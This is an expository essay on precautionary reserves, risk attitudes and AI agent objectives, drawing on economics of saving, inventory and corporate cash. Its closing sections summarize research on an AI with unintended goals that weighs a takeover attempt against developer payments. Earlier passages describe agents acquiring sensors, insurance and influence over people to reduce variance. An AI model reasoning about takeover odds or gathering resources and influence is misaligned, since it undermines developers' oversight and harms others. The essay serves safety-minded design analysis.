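Zeldes (1989), in *Optimal Consumption with Stochastic Income*, compared Hall's household with one that has constant relative risk aversion, as with log utility. Nobody had found an exact formula for such a household's consumption when its labour income is uncertain, so he computed it numerically. It was "often dramatically different" from the certainty-equivalent amount. He argued that this difference helps to explain why people's spending responds so strongly to temporary income, why spending grows even when safe interest rates are low, and why the elderly spend so little of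 what they have.

The stock example shows the same kind of difference on a small scale. In the table, the later supply is either 0 or 8, and the agent's starting amount varies. If the later supply were certain to be 4, the two agents would make identical choices.

| Units now | Quadratic agent uses now | Log agent uses now | Log agent's reserve | Share of one more unit that the log agent uses now |
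|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4.00 | 2.54 | 1.46 | 0.61 |
| 10 | 7.00 | 6.00 | 1.00 | 0.56 |
| 20 | 12.00 | 11.37 | 0.63 | 0.52 |

The quadratic agent always uses half of any extra unit now. The log agent uses more than half, because an extra unit also reduces its need for a reserve, and this effect is largest when it has little. The log agent also expects its use to grow, from 6 units now to 8 later in the middle row, while the quadratic agent expects to use 7 in both periods. Blanchard and Mankiw write in *Consumption* that, under more plausible attitudes to risk, uncertainty lowers consumption, raises its expected growth and makes it respond more to news about income.

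The first row shows the main drawback of quadratic loss. An agent with 4 units uses all of them now, and half the time it has nothing later.

### What goes wrong in bad and good outcomes

Rare disasters make the lack of a buffer more serious. Suppose the agent has 10 units now, and later it has a 99% chance of receiving 4.07 units and a 1% chance of losing 3, so the mean is still 4. The quadratic agent still carries over 3 units, and the disaster leaves it with nothing. The log agent carries over 3.46 and has 0.46 left after the disaster.

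The quadratic agent values a unit more when it has fewer units, but not by much. With a target of 20, a unit is worth 20 when the agent has nothing and 13 when it has 7, a ratio of about one and a half. If running out would cause real damage, such as a hospital losing power, the loss function understates that damage and the agent will plan badly for it.

Quadratic loss also penalizes a surplus as much as a shortfall of the same size. With a target of 20, having 26 units is as bad as having 14. The agent would throw away the 6 extra units if it could, and it would give up as much to get rid of them as it would to get from 14 to 20. An agent managing a warehouse could therefore refuse useful deliveries or destroy good stock.

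It is tempting to fix this by counting only shortfalls, so that a surplus costs nothing, but that brings the precautionary motive back. Suppose the target in the stock example is 8 and the agent ignores anything above it. Marginal utility then falls in a straight line to zero at 8 units and stays at zero, which makes it convex. The first-order condition with a supply of 0 or 8 becomes

8 − (10 − s) = ½(8 − s) + ½ · 0,

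and its solution is s = 4. With a certain supply of 4, the agent would carry 3. It now holds a reserve of 1 unit, exactly as the log agent does. The penalty for having too much in the good outcome is what had offset the agent's concern about having too little in the bad one. The same thing happens if the objective still penalizes surplus but the agent can discard it for free, because it then never has to bear the penalty.

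Weber, Shafir and Blais note that variance counts deviations above and below the mean equally, although most people are far more concerned about those below it. Someone who asks an agent with quadratic loss to guard against shortages may therefore be surprised that it works just as hard to avoid surpluses.

The agent's dislike of gambles also grows as it approaches the target. Absolute risk aversion is 1/(t − c), which rises without limit as c gets close to t. With a target of 20, an agent facing an even chance of gaining or losing 1 unit would give up the following amounts to avoid the gamble:

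| Units held | Absolute risk aversion | Amount it would give up |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| 15 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| 19 | 1.00 | 0.41 |

An agent that has nearly finished its task is thus the most willing to turn down a favourable gamble. It would also give up the most expected progress to reduce the variance, if it found an action that did so.

### Setting the target

The target doesn't affect the reserve as long as the theorem's conditions hold, but it strongly affects everything else the agent does. To keep the surplus penalty from applying, the designer should set the target at or above the largest amount the agent could have in any period. In the stock example with 10 units now, the agent never has more than 11, so a target of 11 is enough. With that target, the agent has no reason to discard anything, so it doesn't matter whether discarding is free.

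Setting the target much higher than this is a mistake. The utility function can be expanded as

−(t − c)²/2 = tc − c²/2 − t²/2.

If t is much larger than c, the first term dominates and utility is almost a straight line. An agent with 7 units and a target of 1,000 values the next unit at 993, and with 100 units it still values the next one at 900. If the effort of acquiring each unit reduced its utility by 5, it would keep acquiring units until it had 995. With a target of 20, it would stop at 15.

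If each unit carried over becomes 2 units and the later supply averages 4, the first-order condition gives s = (t + 2)/5, however much that supply varies.

| Target | Carried over | Used now | Available later, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 4.4 | 5.6 | 12.8 |
| 40 | 8.4 | 1.6 | 20.8 |
| 48 | 10.0 | 0 | 24.0 |

The log agent would carry only 4 units if the supply were certain. The quadratic agent with a target of 48 carries everything, although its precautionary reserve is zero. It accumulates because the target is out of reach and waiting brings the agent closer to it.

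Hall's household is at this end of the range. Econ-ARK's *The Random Walk Model of Consumption* assumes that the consumer is too poor ever to reach the satiation point, and Violante restricts consumption to amounts below it. The assumption is sensible for a household that always wants more, but results from this literature therefore describe an agent that is never satisfied. A designer who copies the model with its unreachable target gets an agent that has no precautionary motive but still wants almost everything it can get.

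For a task with a definite end, the designer would normally want a target that the agent can reach. Bostrom's paperclip maker has a 0.9 chance of making each clip sound. If it minimizes the squared distance between the number of sound clips and 32, batches of 35 and 36 tie for best, with an expected loss of 3.40 each, so it has no reason to make a 37th clip. But with 35 clips it has only a 53% chance of filling the order.

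The designer can improve those odds by adding a margin to the target. With a target of 36 sound clips, the agent makes 40, and the chance of getting at least 32 rises to about 98%. The agent would make the same four extra clips if exactly nine tenths of every batch were sound, so they are not a precautionary reserve. The designer sets the margin in advance, and the agent will not enlarge it when faults become harder to predict.

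Quadratic loss limits production only if surplus clips increase the agent's loss. If the agent can make and scrap clips without penalty, each extra clip slightly reduces the expected shortfall, so the agent again makes them without limit.

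## Checking the environment for features that bring reserves back

Free scrapping is one of several features of an environment that can undo the effect of a quadratic objective. The Simon–Theil theorem also requires that no limit binds, that no action changes the spread of the noise, and that the agent trusts its own forecasts. A designer has to check these conditions in the environment where the agent will work, because two agents with the same loss function can hold very different stocks in different environments.

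### Limits on borrowing and on running out

Suppose an agent has 19 units now. Next period it will receive either 0 or 32, with equal chance, and in the last period it will receive 16. Stored units neither grow nor spoil. The marginal utility of consuming c units in a period is 40 − c, so the satiation point is 40.

If the agent can borrow, it spreads its expected total of 51 units evenly over the three periods, so it uses 17 now and carries over 2. If it then receives nothing, it borrows 7 units against the last supply and uses 9 in each of the two remaining periods.

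Now suppose the stock can never fall below zero. After receiving nothing, the agent can use only what it carried over. After receiving 32, it can still split what it has evenly over the two periods left. The first-order condition becomes

40 − (19 − s) = ½(40 − s) + ½(40 − (48 + s)/2),

or 21 + s = 28 − ¾s, which gives s = 4.

| | Borrowing allowed | No borrowing |
|---|---|---|
| Used now | 17 | 15 |
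| Carried over | 2 | 4 |
| Used later, if the next supply is 0 | 9, then 9 | 4, then 16 |
| Used later, if the next supply is 32 | 25, then 25 | 26, then 26 |

If the next supply were certain to be 16, the agent would use 17 units in every period, carry over 2, and never hit the limit. The precautionary reserve is therefore 2 units, even though the objective is quadratic and the agent never gets near its satiation point.

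Economists had seen this effect in simulations since the 1980s. Carroll, Holm and Kimball (2020), in *Liquidity Constraints and Precautionary Saving*, explain it through the spending rule, which gives the amount the agent uses for each amount m it has. In the second period of the example, an agent with less than 16 units would like to borrow but can't, so it uses everything. Above 16 units, it uses half of each extra unit and keeps the rest. The rule is therefore concave, with a slope of 1 up to 16 units and ½ beyond.

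The value of having one more unit is the marginal utility of what the agent uses, V′(m) = u′(c(m)). With quadratic utility this is 40 − c(m), which falls steeply up to 16 units and half as steeply after that. It is a convex function of m, although u′ itself is a straight line. Carroll and colleagues write the prudence of the value function as

−V‴/V″ = (−u‴/u″) · c′ − c″/c′.

For quadratic utility the first term is zero. The second is positive wherever the spending rule bends downward, so the limit makes the agent prudent even though its utility function does not. An agent at its limit cannot spread a loss over time and has to take it all at once, so it saves beforehand to make that less likely.

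### Where the limit matters and where it doesn't

An earlier paper with the same title, *Liquidity Constraints and Precautionary Saving* (Carroll and Kimball, 2001), shows exactly when uncertainty leads a quadratic agent to hold a larger stock. At the stock the agent would choose without uncertainty, the limit must bind in some outcomes but not all.

In the example, the agent would have 18 units next period if the supply were certain, 2 more than it needs to avoid the limit. A spread of 2 units either way therefore has no effect.

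| Next supply | Stock carried over | Precautionary reserve |
|---|---|---|
| 16 for certain | 2 | 0 |
| 14 or 18 | 2 | 0 |
| 7 or 25 | 3 | 1 |
| 0 or 32 | 4 | 2 |

A log agent responds a little to any spread, but this agent doesn't respond until the spread is wide enough to reach the limit. A tester who tried only 14 or 18 would therefore wrongly conclude that it has no precautionary motive. More variance doesn't always increase the stock. In the row with 7 or 25, adding or removing another 3 units at random leaves the stock at 3, because no outcome crosses the limit.

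The motive also spreads to earlier periods. With one more period added at the start, the agent begins with 19 units and receives 17 in the second period, 0 or 32 in the third and 16 in the last. If the third supply were surely 16, it would carry 2 units out of the first period. With 0 or 32 it carries 3.4, although it cannot run out for another two periods. Carroll and colleagues think this may explain why many households give precaution as their main reason for saving, while relatively few report ever having been unable to borrow. The fact that an agent has never run out is therefore poor evidence that the limit doesn't affect it, because it may have avoided running out by holding a reserve.

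A second limit can weaken the motive. Suppose a new rule requires the agent in the three-period example to carry over at least 4 units. It now carries 4 whether or not the next supply is certain, so its precautionary reserve falls from 2 to zero. Carroll and Kimball call this "hiding" the first limit. They show that adding a limit that hides another raises total saving even though it lowers the precautionary part. Such a rule would therefore not help a designer who wants the agent to hold less.

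A test can also miss the motive when the agent has too little to save. If the agent had only 10 units now and could not borrow, it would use all of them whether its supply was certain or uncertain. A test at 10 units would therefore show no reserve, whereas a test at 19 would show one of 2 units. A large enough risk can also make a borrowing limit irrelevant. Carroll and colleagues give the example of a retired person who saves so much for nursing care they might need that a ban on borrowing never affects them.

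To check for a limit, the designer can work out the agent's rule as if there were none, then run it through the best and worst plausible supplies. If the rule ever requires a negative stock, or more credit than the agent can get, the limit will matter. In the example, the lowest stock is −7, so a guaranteed credit line of 7 units would remove the reserve completely, and each unit of credit up to that amount lowers the reserve by two sevenths of a unit. The agent must believe the guarantee, because an agent that expects to lose its credit in bad times has the same incentive to hold a reserve as one with no credit. Carroll and Kimball suggest that this is why governments that doubt their access to international lenders may save before they need to.

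An upper limit on storage has the opposite effect. Suppose the agent can borrow freely but can keep no more than 5 units after the second period. A supply of 32 then forces it to use more than it would like, so a unit carried into that outcome is worth less. The agent carries over 0.86 units instead of 2, which makes its reserve negative. The designer therefore needs to know whether the limit is a minimum or a maximum.

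The satiation point can also act as a limit if the agent is free to discard what it doesn't want, and a long run of good luck can carry an agent past a target that seemed out of reach. With 10 units at the start, later supplies of 0 or 8 and a target of 20, the most an agent could use in any one period of a three-period plan is 12. In a thirty-period plan it is just over 20. Carroll and Kimball point out that any chance of passing the satiation point, however remote, makes the spending rule nonlinear in earlier periods. They regard this as a reason to stop using quadratic utility to model households. It is a smaller problem for a designer, since the probability of 29 lucky supplies in a row is about one in 500 million, and so remote a possibility would barely change the stock the agent keeps. The problem becomes serious when the target is low enough for ordinary luck to reach it.

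### Paying for a smaller spread

The theorem's requirement that no action changes the noise is even harder to meet. A quadratic agent ignores variance only because its actions can't change it. Variance adds directly to the agent's expected loss, so the agent will reduce it if it can.

Suppose an agent's results are on target on average, but vary with a standard deviation of 10. Its expected loss is 10² = 100. A device that halves the standard deviation lowers the loss to 5² = 25. The agent would accept being up to 8.66 units off target on average to get the device, because that adds 8.66², or about 75, to the loss, which is the amount the device saves. The noise alone would not lead it to store any extra units.

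A second device that halves the noise again saves 18.75, a third saves 4.69, a fourth 1.17 and a fifth 0.29. If each device adds 1 to the agent's loss, the agent buys four. If devices add nothing to its loss, it never stops buying, like the paperclip maker that keeps running tests. Without noise it would buy none, so the four devices are a precautionary reserve by the definition used so far, held as equipment instead of idle stock. This could be the worse form for someone who worries about how much an agent acquires, because spare wire stays in a warehouse, while devices that reduce noise in the world affect other people.

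The same calculation applies to the controller in QuantEcon's lecture, which keeps a quantity near zero and applies the same correction at every noise level. Cutting the standard deviation of its noise from 3 to 1 would lower its total expected loss by 224, as much as starting exactly on target instead of 12.3 units away.

Insurance also reduces the spread. In the two-period stock example with a target of 20, uncertainty about the later supply raised the quadratic agent's loss from 169 to 177. The agent would accept a sure later supply of 3.39 in place of an even chance of 0 or 8, so it would give up to 0.61 units of expected supply for insurance.

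The agent would also benefit from learning the later supply before deciding how much to store. Its expected loss would fall from 177 to 173, and it would give up 0.31 units now for that early notice, even though the notice doesn't change how much arrives.

An agent's actions may also give it information. Van de Water and Willems note that a controller can influence what it will later observe, which control engineers call the dual effect. In the standard problem with linear dynamics and additive noise, this gives the agent no reason to experiment, because it can subtract the known effect of its own action. But if some actions reveal more about the world than others, the agent may choose an action partly to learn from it. Bostrom's paperclip maker does this when it uses resources to count its paperclips again.

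To check for this, the designer has to list what the agent could buy, build, trade or measure, and ask whether any of it would narrow the spread of the final result. Checking the stock alone isn't enough, because a quadratic agent may acquire sensors and insurance while keeping exactly as many spare units as the theorem predicts.

### When actions have uncertain effects

Some actions increase the spread of outcomes, and an agent with quadratic loss does less of them. In *Uncertainty and the effectiveness of policy*, Brainard (1967) studied a policymaker who is unsure how strongly the economy will respond, and found that the best policy differs significantly from the best policy under certainty.

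Suppose each unit of action moves a quantity by b units, where b has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5, and the target is 10. An action of size a produces ab, so the expected loss is

E(ab − 10)² = (a − 10)² + 0.25a².

If b were certain to be 1, the best action would be 10. With b uncertain, each unit of action also adds noise, and the best action is 8. The outcome then falls short of the target by 2 on average, but the expected loss is 20, compared with 25 for an action of 10.

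| Standard deviation of b | Best action | Expected loss | Expected loss from an action of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 8 | 20 | 25 |
| 1 | 5 | 50 | 100 |
| 2 | 2 | 80 | 400 |

Certainty equivalence also fails here under van de Water and Willems's definition, which is based on the average of the actions an agent would take if it knew b in advance. Those actions are 20 if b is 0.5 and 6.67 if b is 1.5, and their average is 13.3. Neither 13.3 nor 10 is a good estimate of the best action.

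According to *monetary policy and uncertainty*, Bank of England staff took up Brainard's idea to see whether doubt about the effects of interest rates could justify changing rates more slowly or smoothly. *Uncertainty and Simple Monetary Policy Rules* explains that economists had earlier been content with Theil's result because they were fairly confident they could identify the right model of the economy, which would leave only additive noise. A designer who relies on Theil's result likewise assumes that the agent knows the right model of its surroundings.

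Brainard's effect makes the agent do less, and whether that shrinks or enlarges its stock depends on the action. If each unit of effort brings in an uncertain amount, the agent makes less effort and ends up with less on average. But if the action is getting rid of a surplus of 10 units, the agent clears only 8 on average and is left with 2 it would otherwise have cleared.

The effect reverses when the uncertainty applies to what the agent leaves uncorrected. Suppose an agent is 10 units off target and can correct part of the gap now. Its loss is the square of the correction plus the square of the final gap. If the rest of the gap stays as it is, the best correction is 5. If the rest is multiplied by 0.5 or 1.5 with equal probability, the best correction rises to 5.56. The average multiplier is still 1, but the average of its square is 1.25, so the expected loss from leaving a given gap is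 25% higher.

The return on storage can be uncertain because stored goods may spoil or gain value. Carroll and Kimball show that a quadratic agent responds to this risk even without limits, and that the result depends heavily on how returns and supplies move together. In the stock example with 10 units now, let each stored unit become 0.5 or 1.5 units, with a mean of 1.

| Later supply and return on storage | Stock carried over |
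|---|---|
| Supply surely 4, return surely 1 | 3.00 |
| Supply 0 or 8, return 0.5 or 1.5, unrelated | 2.67 |
| Return 1.5 when supply is 0, and 0.5 when it is 8 | 3.56 |
| Return 0.5 when supply is 0, and 1.5 when it is 8 | 1.78 |

Goods that hold their value best in lean times give the quadratic agent a reserve of 0.56 units. Goods that lose value in lean times reduce its stock by more than a third. Checking supply and return separately would not reveal this, because their means and spreads are the same in the last three rows.

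The designer can check whether any uncertain number in the agent's model of the world multiplies the agent's action, its stock or a gap it leaves uncorrected. If one does, the designer should work out the best action directly instead of replacing that number with its mean.

### Distrust of the model

So far the agent has known the probabilities it faces. Hansen and Sargent study a planner that distrusts its model. It keeps the two-step procedure but uses pessimistic forecasts. They represent this as a game against an imaginary opponent who shifts the mean of each shock in the direction that hurts the planner most. The opponent faces a penalty that rises with the square of the shift, measured in standard deviations. A parameter θ sets the size of the penalty, so a lower θ means more distrust.

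In the stock example, let the target be 20 and let the later supply be normally distributed, with a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 4. If the planner forecasts 4 − d instead of 4, its first-order condition is

20 − (10 − s) = 20 − s − (4 − d),

which gives s = 3 + d/2. If the cost of a shift of w standard deviations is ½θw² and θ is 112, the opponent chooses d = 2. The planner therefore stores as if only 2 units were coming, and carries over 4. This is the same stock as the log agent's when it faces 0 or 8.

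| Standard deviation of supply | Target | Forecast the agent uses | Stock carried over |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 4.00 | 3.00 |
| 2 | 20 | 3.53 | 3.24 |
| 4 | 20 | 2.00 | 4.00 |
| 4 | 30 | 0.46 | 4.77 |

Without noise, the opponent has no effect and the stock returns to 3. The difference is therefore a true precautionary reserve. QuantEcon's *Robust Consumption Smoothing and Precautionary Savings* likewise describes saving by a consumer who distrusts his income model as a form of precautionary saving.

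The last row shows another drawback, which is that the target no longer cancels out. A higher target makes a supply shortfall more harmful, so the opponent distorts the forecast more and the reserve grows. An out-of-reach target already makes a quadratic agent accumulate when waiting earns a return, and here it also increases the agent's reserve.

Hansen and Sargent apply this to Hall's household, with numbers fitted to postwar United States data. Without distrust, the household expects its consumption to stay level. With a small amount of distrust, its consumption starts lower and rises, and the gap below its satiation point shrinks by an average of 0.24% per period. It saves exactly as much as a trusting household that is slightly more patient, with a discount factor of 0.9995 instead of 0.9971.

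A tester who watches the agent at only one noise level therefore can't tell distrust from patience. Raising the noise can separate them, because a distrustful agent saves more as the noise grows, while a more patient quadratic agent would save the same amount at every level.

The same behaviour can come from an agent that trusts its model completely. Hansen and Sargent show that the planner's actions match those of an agent with "risk-sensitive" preferences, which applies an exponential function to its future losses before averaging them, so that the worst outcomes count for more. A designer might add this weighting to a quadratic objective because penalizing disasters heavily seems prudent. The weighting brings back the precautionary motive just as distorted forecasts do, but inspecting the forecasts would not reveal it.

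To check for distrust, the designer should compare the forecasts the agent acts on with its best estimates. A gap that widens with the noise is a sign of distrust. The designer should also confirm that the objective averages the losses themselves and not a curved function of them.

### The checks in order

An environment is open when the designer can't list in advance everything that might happen to the agent or everything it might do. A warehouse system that can only reorder from one supplier has a fairly closed environment, while an agent that can spend money and make contracts on the internet has an open one. The checks should start with limits, because a limit can hide the effects of other features and make later test results look better than they should.

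1. **Can the agent run out, or run out of credit, in some outcomes but not in others?** In an open environment the answer is almost always yes. Physical stocks can't go below zero, and no lender offers unlimited credit. The designer can repair this with a guaranteed allowance that covers the worst plausible shortfall, if someone is willing to bear that risk.
2. **Can the agent discard a surplus for free, and could it ever have one?** It usually can discard things, so passing this check depends on setting the target high enough. That conflicts with the wish for a target the agent can reach.
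3. **Can it pay to narrow the spread?** This check is the most likely to fail and the hardest to repair. Sensors, backup systems, insurance and influence over other people all make results steadier, and closing off one of them leaves the others. The perimeter defences in Bostrom's example belong here, and quadratic loss gives an agent a reason to build them if they make its results less variable.
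4. **Does anything uncertain multiply the agent's actions or holdings?** This will often be true, since an agent in unfamiliar surroundings rarely knows exactly what its actions will do. The effect may be to lower the stock, so the designer should calculate its direction before trying to remove it.
5. **Does the agent distort its forecasts or give extra weight to its worst losses?** The designer has the most control over this one, because it concerns the agent more than its surroundings. Passing it means accepting an agent that is more exposed to errors in its own model.
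6. **Does the stock rise when the spread widens?** The behavioural test comes last because the earlier answers determine how to run it. The agent should start with enough to carry something over, the spread should be wide enough to reach any limit, and the tester should count equipment, insurance and measurements along with spare units.

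## Using risk neutrality

Most of these checks matter less for a risk-neutral agent, which ranks gambles over a quantity by their mean alone. Its utility is linear, so it values each extra unit the same however many it already has. In the stock example, a wider spread in the later supply therefore can't change the value of a stored unit.

Without a return on storage, the agent is indifferent among all stock levels, but even a small gain or loss determines the choice. If each unit carried over becomes 1.1 units, the agent carries over all 10, whether the later supply is certain to be 4 or equally likely to be 0 or 8. If each unit shrinks to 0.9, the agent carries over nothing in either case. The precautionary reserve is zero at both rates because uncertainty about supply doesn't change the amount carried over.

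The linear agent also gains nothing from steadier results. In the same example, it would give up no expected supply for insurance, while the quadratic agent would give up 0.61 units. A ban on borrowing gives the linear agent no reason to save, because it values a lean period followed by a rich one as much as two average ones.

### Neutral about money, but not about stock

A risk-neutral agent is always neutral about some particular quantity, and the designer has to decide which. Suppose a warehouse agent maximizes expected profit, so it is risk-neutral about money. It controls stock, and profit isn't linear in stock, because each unit up to the level of demand earns a margin and each unit beyond that costs money to keep or scrap.

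Operations researchers call this the newsvendor problem, after a seller who must buy the day's papers before knowing how many people will want one. Khokhlov (2026), in *Multi-period Newsvendor Model*, names a 1951 paper by Arrow and colleagues as one of its first formulations. Let cᵤ be the cost of each unit of unmet demand, cₒ the cost of each surplus unit, and F(q) the probability that demand is no more than q. If the agent already has q units, one more saves cᵤ with probability 1 − F(q) and wastes cₒ with probability F(q). The agent keeps adding units until the two balance:

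cᵤ(1 − F(q)) = cₒF(q), so F(q) = cᵤ/(cᵤ + cₒ).

Rahimian, Bayraksan and Homem-de-Mello call this ratio the critical ratio in *Distributionally Robust Newsvendor Problems with Variation Distance*. If a shortage costs 9 per unit and a surplus costs 1, the ratio is 0.9, and the agent stocks enough to meet demand nine times out of ten. The table gives the best stock when demand is normally distributed with a mean of 100.

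| Cost of shortage | Cost of surplus | Demand surely 100 | Standard deviation 10 | Standard deviation 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 1 | 100 | 113 | 126 |
| 1 | 1 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 9 | 100 | 87 | 74 |

The 26 extra units in the top right cell are a precautionary reserve, since the agent would hold 100 if demand were certain. The agent's utility is linear in money throughout.

When the noise is small, doubling its spread doubles this reserve but roughly quadruples the log agent's reserve in the stock example. This reserve therefore shrinks much more slowly as the noise falls. The two differ because the value of a stocked unit drops suddenly from 9 to −1 at the level of demand, while the log agent's marginal utility changes gradually.

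The newsvendor will also pay to reduce the noise. With costs of 9 and 1, its expected cost at the best stock level is about 35 when the standard deviation is 20 and about 18 when it is 10, so it would pay up to about 17 for a forecast that halves the standard deviation. An agent that is risk-neutral about money can still have a reason to acquire sensors and information if they raise its expected profit.

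A designer could remove the reserve by telling the agent that shortages and surpluses cost the same. The agent would then stock 100 units and run short half the time. If a shortage actually cost nine times as much as a surplus, the expected cost would rise from 35 to 80. This method removes the reserve only when demand is symmetric, because an agent with equal costs stocks the median demand rather than the mean. If demand is 90 on nine days out of ten and 190 on the tenth, the mean is 100, but the agent stocks 90.

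The same rule gives a definite stopping point to the paperclip maker, which has an order for 32 clips and a 0.9 chance of making each one sound. If the objective penalizes each missing clip nine times as heavily as each spare one, the agent adds clips until the chance of falling short is below 10%, which happens at 38. If the penalty for a missing clip is 99 times as heavy, it makes 41.

### Why the costs are hard to set

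The cost of a surplus depends on what happens to unsold goods. Khokhlov's data come from a clothing manufacturer, with the price scaled to 100 and the cost of making each item to 60. If unsold clothes were worthless, a surplus item would cost 60 and a missed sale 40, which gives a ratio of 0.4. But unsold clothes can be sold later, and Khokhlov puts the cost of holding an item for one period at 2.8. The formula Khokhlov derives for this case gives a ratio of 0.93. With a mean demand of 100 and a standard deviation of 20, the best stock would rise from 95 to 130. A designer who gives an agent durable goods to manage should therefore expect a larger buffer, even though the agent's attitude to risk is the same.

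The buffer is not a sign of risk aversion either. Rahimian and colleagues study a buyer who distrusts the demand forecast and guards against the worst plausible alternatives. As the buyer's distrust grows, the order moves steadily from the risk-neutral amount to the amount that makes the worst possible outcome least bad. This can mean ordering more or less, depending on the costs and the forecast.

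Suppose demand could be anything from 40 to 160. If each missing unit costs 9 and each surplus unit costs 1, ordering 148 minimizes the largest possible loss, which is 108 whether demand turns out to be 40 or 160. Now suppose instead that a seller buys at 1 and sells at 10, and loses only the profit of 9 when it misses a sale. This seller's worst outcome is low demand, so the safest order is 40. The risk-neutral order is about 126 in both cases. Making the agent more cautious could therefore increase its stock or cut it by two thirds, depending on whether unmet demand is a loss or only a missed gain.

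### Why firms hoard cash

Companies that maximize their expected payouts hold cash because it can determine whether they survive to make more payouts. The value of an extra dollar therefore depends on how much cash the firm already has.

Suppose a firm's owners are risk neutral and value a unit paid next year at 0.9 of a unit paid today. The firm will gain 1 unit on average next year, but it may make a loss. If it can't cover the loss, it closes. The owners then owe nothing more, but they lose the firm's future, which would have been worth 6 units next year.

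| Next year's cash flow | Cash needed to survive the bad case | Cash the owners leave in the firm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 for certain | 0 | 0 |
| 0 or 2 | 0 | 0 |
| −2 or 4 | 2 | 2 |
| −4 or 6 | 4 | 4 |
| −6 or 8 | 6 | 0 |

If the owners hold 4 units of cash, they give up 4 today. Half the time they get the cash back a year later, which is worth 3.6 to them now, and half the time it saves the firm, whose future is worth 5.4. The average is 4.5, so the cash is worth holding. If they held 6, they would give up 6 for an average of 5.4, so they would rather let the firm close.

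Abel and Panageas (2020), in *Precautionary Saving in a Financially-Constrained Firm*, find the same rise and fall in a fuller model. They state that the shareholders are risk neutral, so risk aversion can't explain why the firm hoards cash. The firm alternates between good periods, when cash flows in, and bad periods of unpredictable length, when it flows out. It can't raise outside money, and it closes if it runs out of cash. In good periods it builds up its cash to a target and pays out everything above that. The target is finite only because the shareholders discount the future at a higher rate than the firm earns on its cash.

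More volatility can raise or lower this target. When losses come faster, the firm runs out of cash sooner, but each dollar also gives it less time to wait for the next good period. If losses are severe enough, holding cash isn't worthwhile. Abel and Panageas also show that the firm's value, as a function of its cash, has a positive third derivative. The limit on outside funds makes the firm prudent, just as a ban on borrowing does for the quadratic agent.

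Bolton, Chen and Wang (2009), in *A Unified Theory of Tobin's q, Corporate Investment, Financing, and Risk Management*, let the firm raise outside money at a cost, which shows how the hoard depends on access to funds. The firm's owners need not be risk neutral, because the firm maximizes a mean calculated with risk-adjusted probabilities, which already allow for investors' dislike of market-wide risk. The paper is therefore weaker evidence than Abel and Panageas's that a purely risk-neutral agent would hoard, although the mechanism is the same.

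In their main example, cash held inside the firm earns 1.5 percentage points a year less than the owners could get elsewhere. The firm starts paying out cash when its holdings reach the following levels:

| What happens when cash runs out | Most cash the firm holds, as a share of its capital |
|---|---|
| The firm closes and sells its assets | 32% |
| It sells new shares, at a fixed cost of 5% of its capital plus 6% of the amount raised | 27% |
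| It sells new shares, at a cost of 6% of the amount raised | 15% |
| It raises money at no cost | 0% |

When the firm is close to forced closure, an extra dollar of cash is worth more than $25 to it. Bolton and colleagues note that if holding cash cost nothing, the firm would have no reason ever to pay any out. A software agent that can store money or computing time for free likewise has no reason to release any, so making outside resources cheap and reliable may reduce its reserve more than changing its attitude to risk would.

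Firms don't always save much cash when outside funds are costly. Chen, Giroud and colleagues (2025), in *What Drives Corporate Savings*, first consider a firm whose productivity changes persistently, so good years tend to follow good years. They find that this firm's motive to save for times when it wants to invest heavily is "quantitatively negligible", because high productivity brings in the cash that the extra investment needs, and low productivity reduces the need to invest. The firm also knows its income for the period before it chooses how much to invest.

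The firm again holds a large reserve when Chen and colleagues add shocks that hit income after it has committed to its investment. With both kinds of shock, the model can match the holdings of real companies, which averaged 22.7% of assets among listed US firms in 2024. An agent that can see a shortfall coming and cut its plans in time may therefore need almost no reserve, even if getting help is expensive. Chen and colleagues discount expected payouts at the risk-free rate, which is appropriate if the owners are risk-neutral, but also if the probabilities have already been adjusted for risk.

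### Accumulation without limit

So far, the costs of surplus or storage have kept the stock finite. If the agent's utility is linear in the stock, or in something it can always buy with the stock, the agent has no satiation point and stops acquiring only when another unit takes more to get than it is worth. If each unit is worth 1 and takes 0.99 of effort to get, the agent never stops.

A return on resources also makes a risk-neutral agent postpone using them. Suppose the agent has 10 units that grow by 5% each period, and it cares equally about what it uses in each of 51 periods. It uses nothing for 50 periods and about 115 units in the last. If the units shrank by 5% instead, it would use all 10 immediately. The saving isn't precautionary, because the agent would do the same under certainty, but it may still be the behaviour the designer was trying to prevent.

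Linear utility also leads to all-or-nothing bets. Suppose the agent can bet any part of its 10 units on a coin flip that it wins 51% of the time, and a win doubles the stake. Betting everything raises its expected holdings by 2%, so it bets everything, and it does so again after each win. After ten rounds, its expected holdings are about 12.2 units. It has about a 1 in 840 chance of holding 10,240 units, and otherwise it has nothing.

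### The price of a risk-neutral agent's cooperation

These bets matter most if one of them is an attempt to seize control. *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), a paper from the research organization Forethought, considers an AI system that has a goal its developers didn't intend, such as making paperclips. The developers could offer to pay it for cooperating and let it spend the money on its goal. If it rebels and fails, it gets nothing.

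Suppose the AI is risk neutral in resources and thinks it has a 50% chance of taking over. Rebelling is worth half of all resources to it, so the developers must offer more than half, even if it fully trusts them to keep their promise. If it thinks there is a 51% chance that they will, the offer has to exceed 0.50/0.51, or about 98%, of all resources, and the AI would have good reason to doubt a promise that large.

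The paper proposes training AIs to have exponential utility instead. If w is the AI's wealth in dollars, its utility is

u(w) = 1 − e^(−αw),

where α is its absolute risk aversion and is the same at every level of wealth. Utility never reaches 1, so even the whole universe is worth only slightly more to this AI than a moderate sum. With a 50% chance of takeover and a 51% chance of payment, it prefers to cooperate if the payment x satisfies

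0.51(1 − e^(−αx)) > 0.50.

With α at 0.01, the answer is about $394. If the AI discounts future payments at 10% a year, that equals a wage of about 10 cents a day.

The comparison is similar for smaller requests. Suppose the developers want the AI to do a task that would lower its chance of a successful takeover from 50% to 49%. The risk-neutral AI would want almost 2% of the universe in return, while the exponential one would want $1.99.

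No payment works if the AI thinks takeover is more likely to succeed than the developers are to pay. The proposal also works only if training an AI on small gambles changes how it treats an enormous one. *Risk-Averse AIs* reports early experiments on language models in which risk aversion learned at low stakes carried over substantially but imperfectly to very high stakes. Those experiments could not include a real opportunity to take over.

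### The reserve that comes with exponential utility

Making the AI risk averse by giving it exponential utility also makes it prudent. Its absolute prudence, −u‴/u″, equals its coefficient of absolute risk aversion, α, at every level of wealth. An agent with a higher α will accept a smaller guaranteed payment in place of a gamble, but it also has a stronger motive to hold a reserve.

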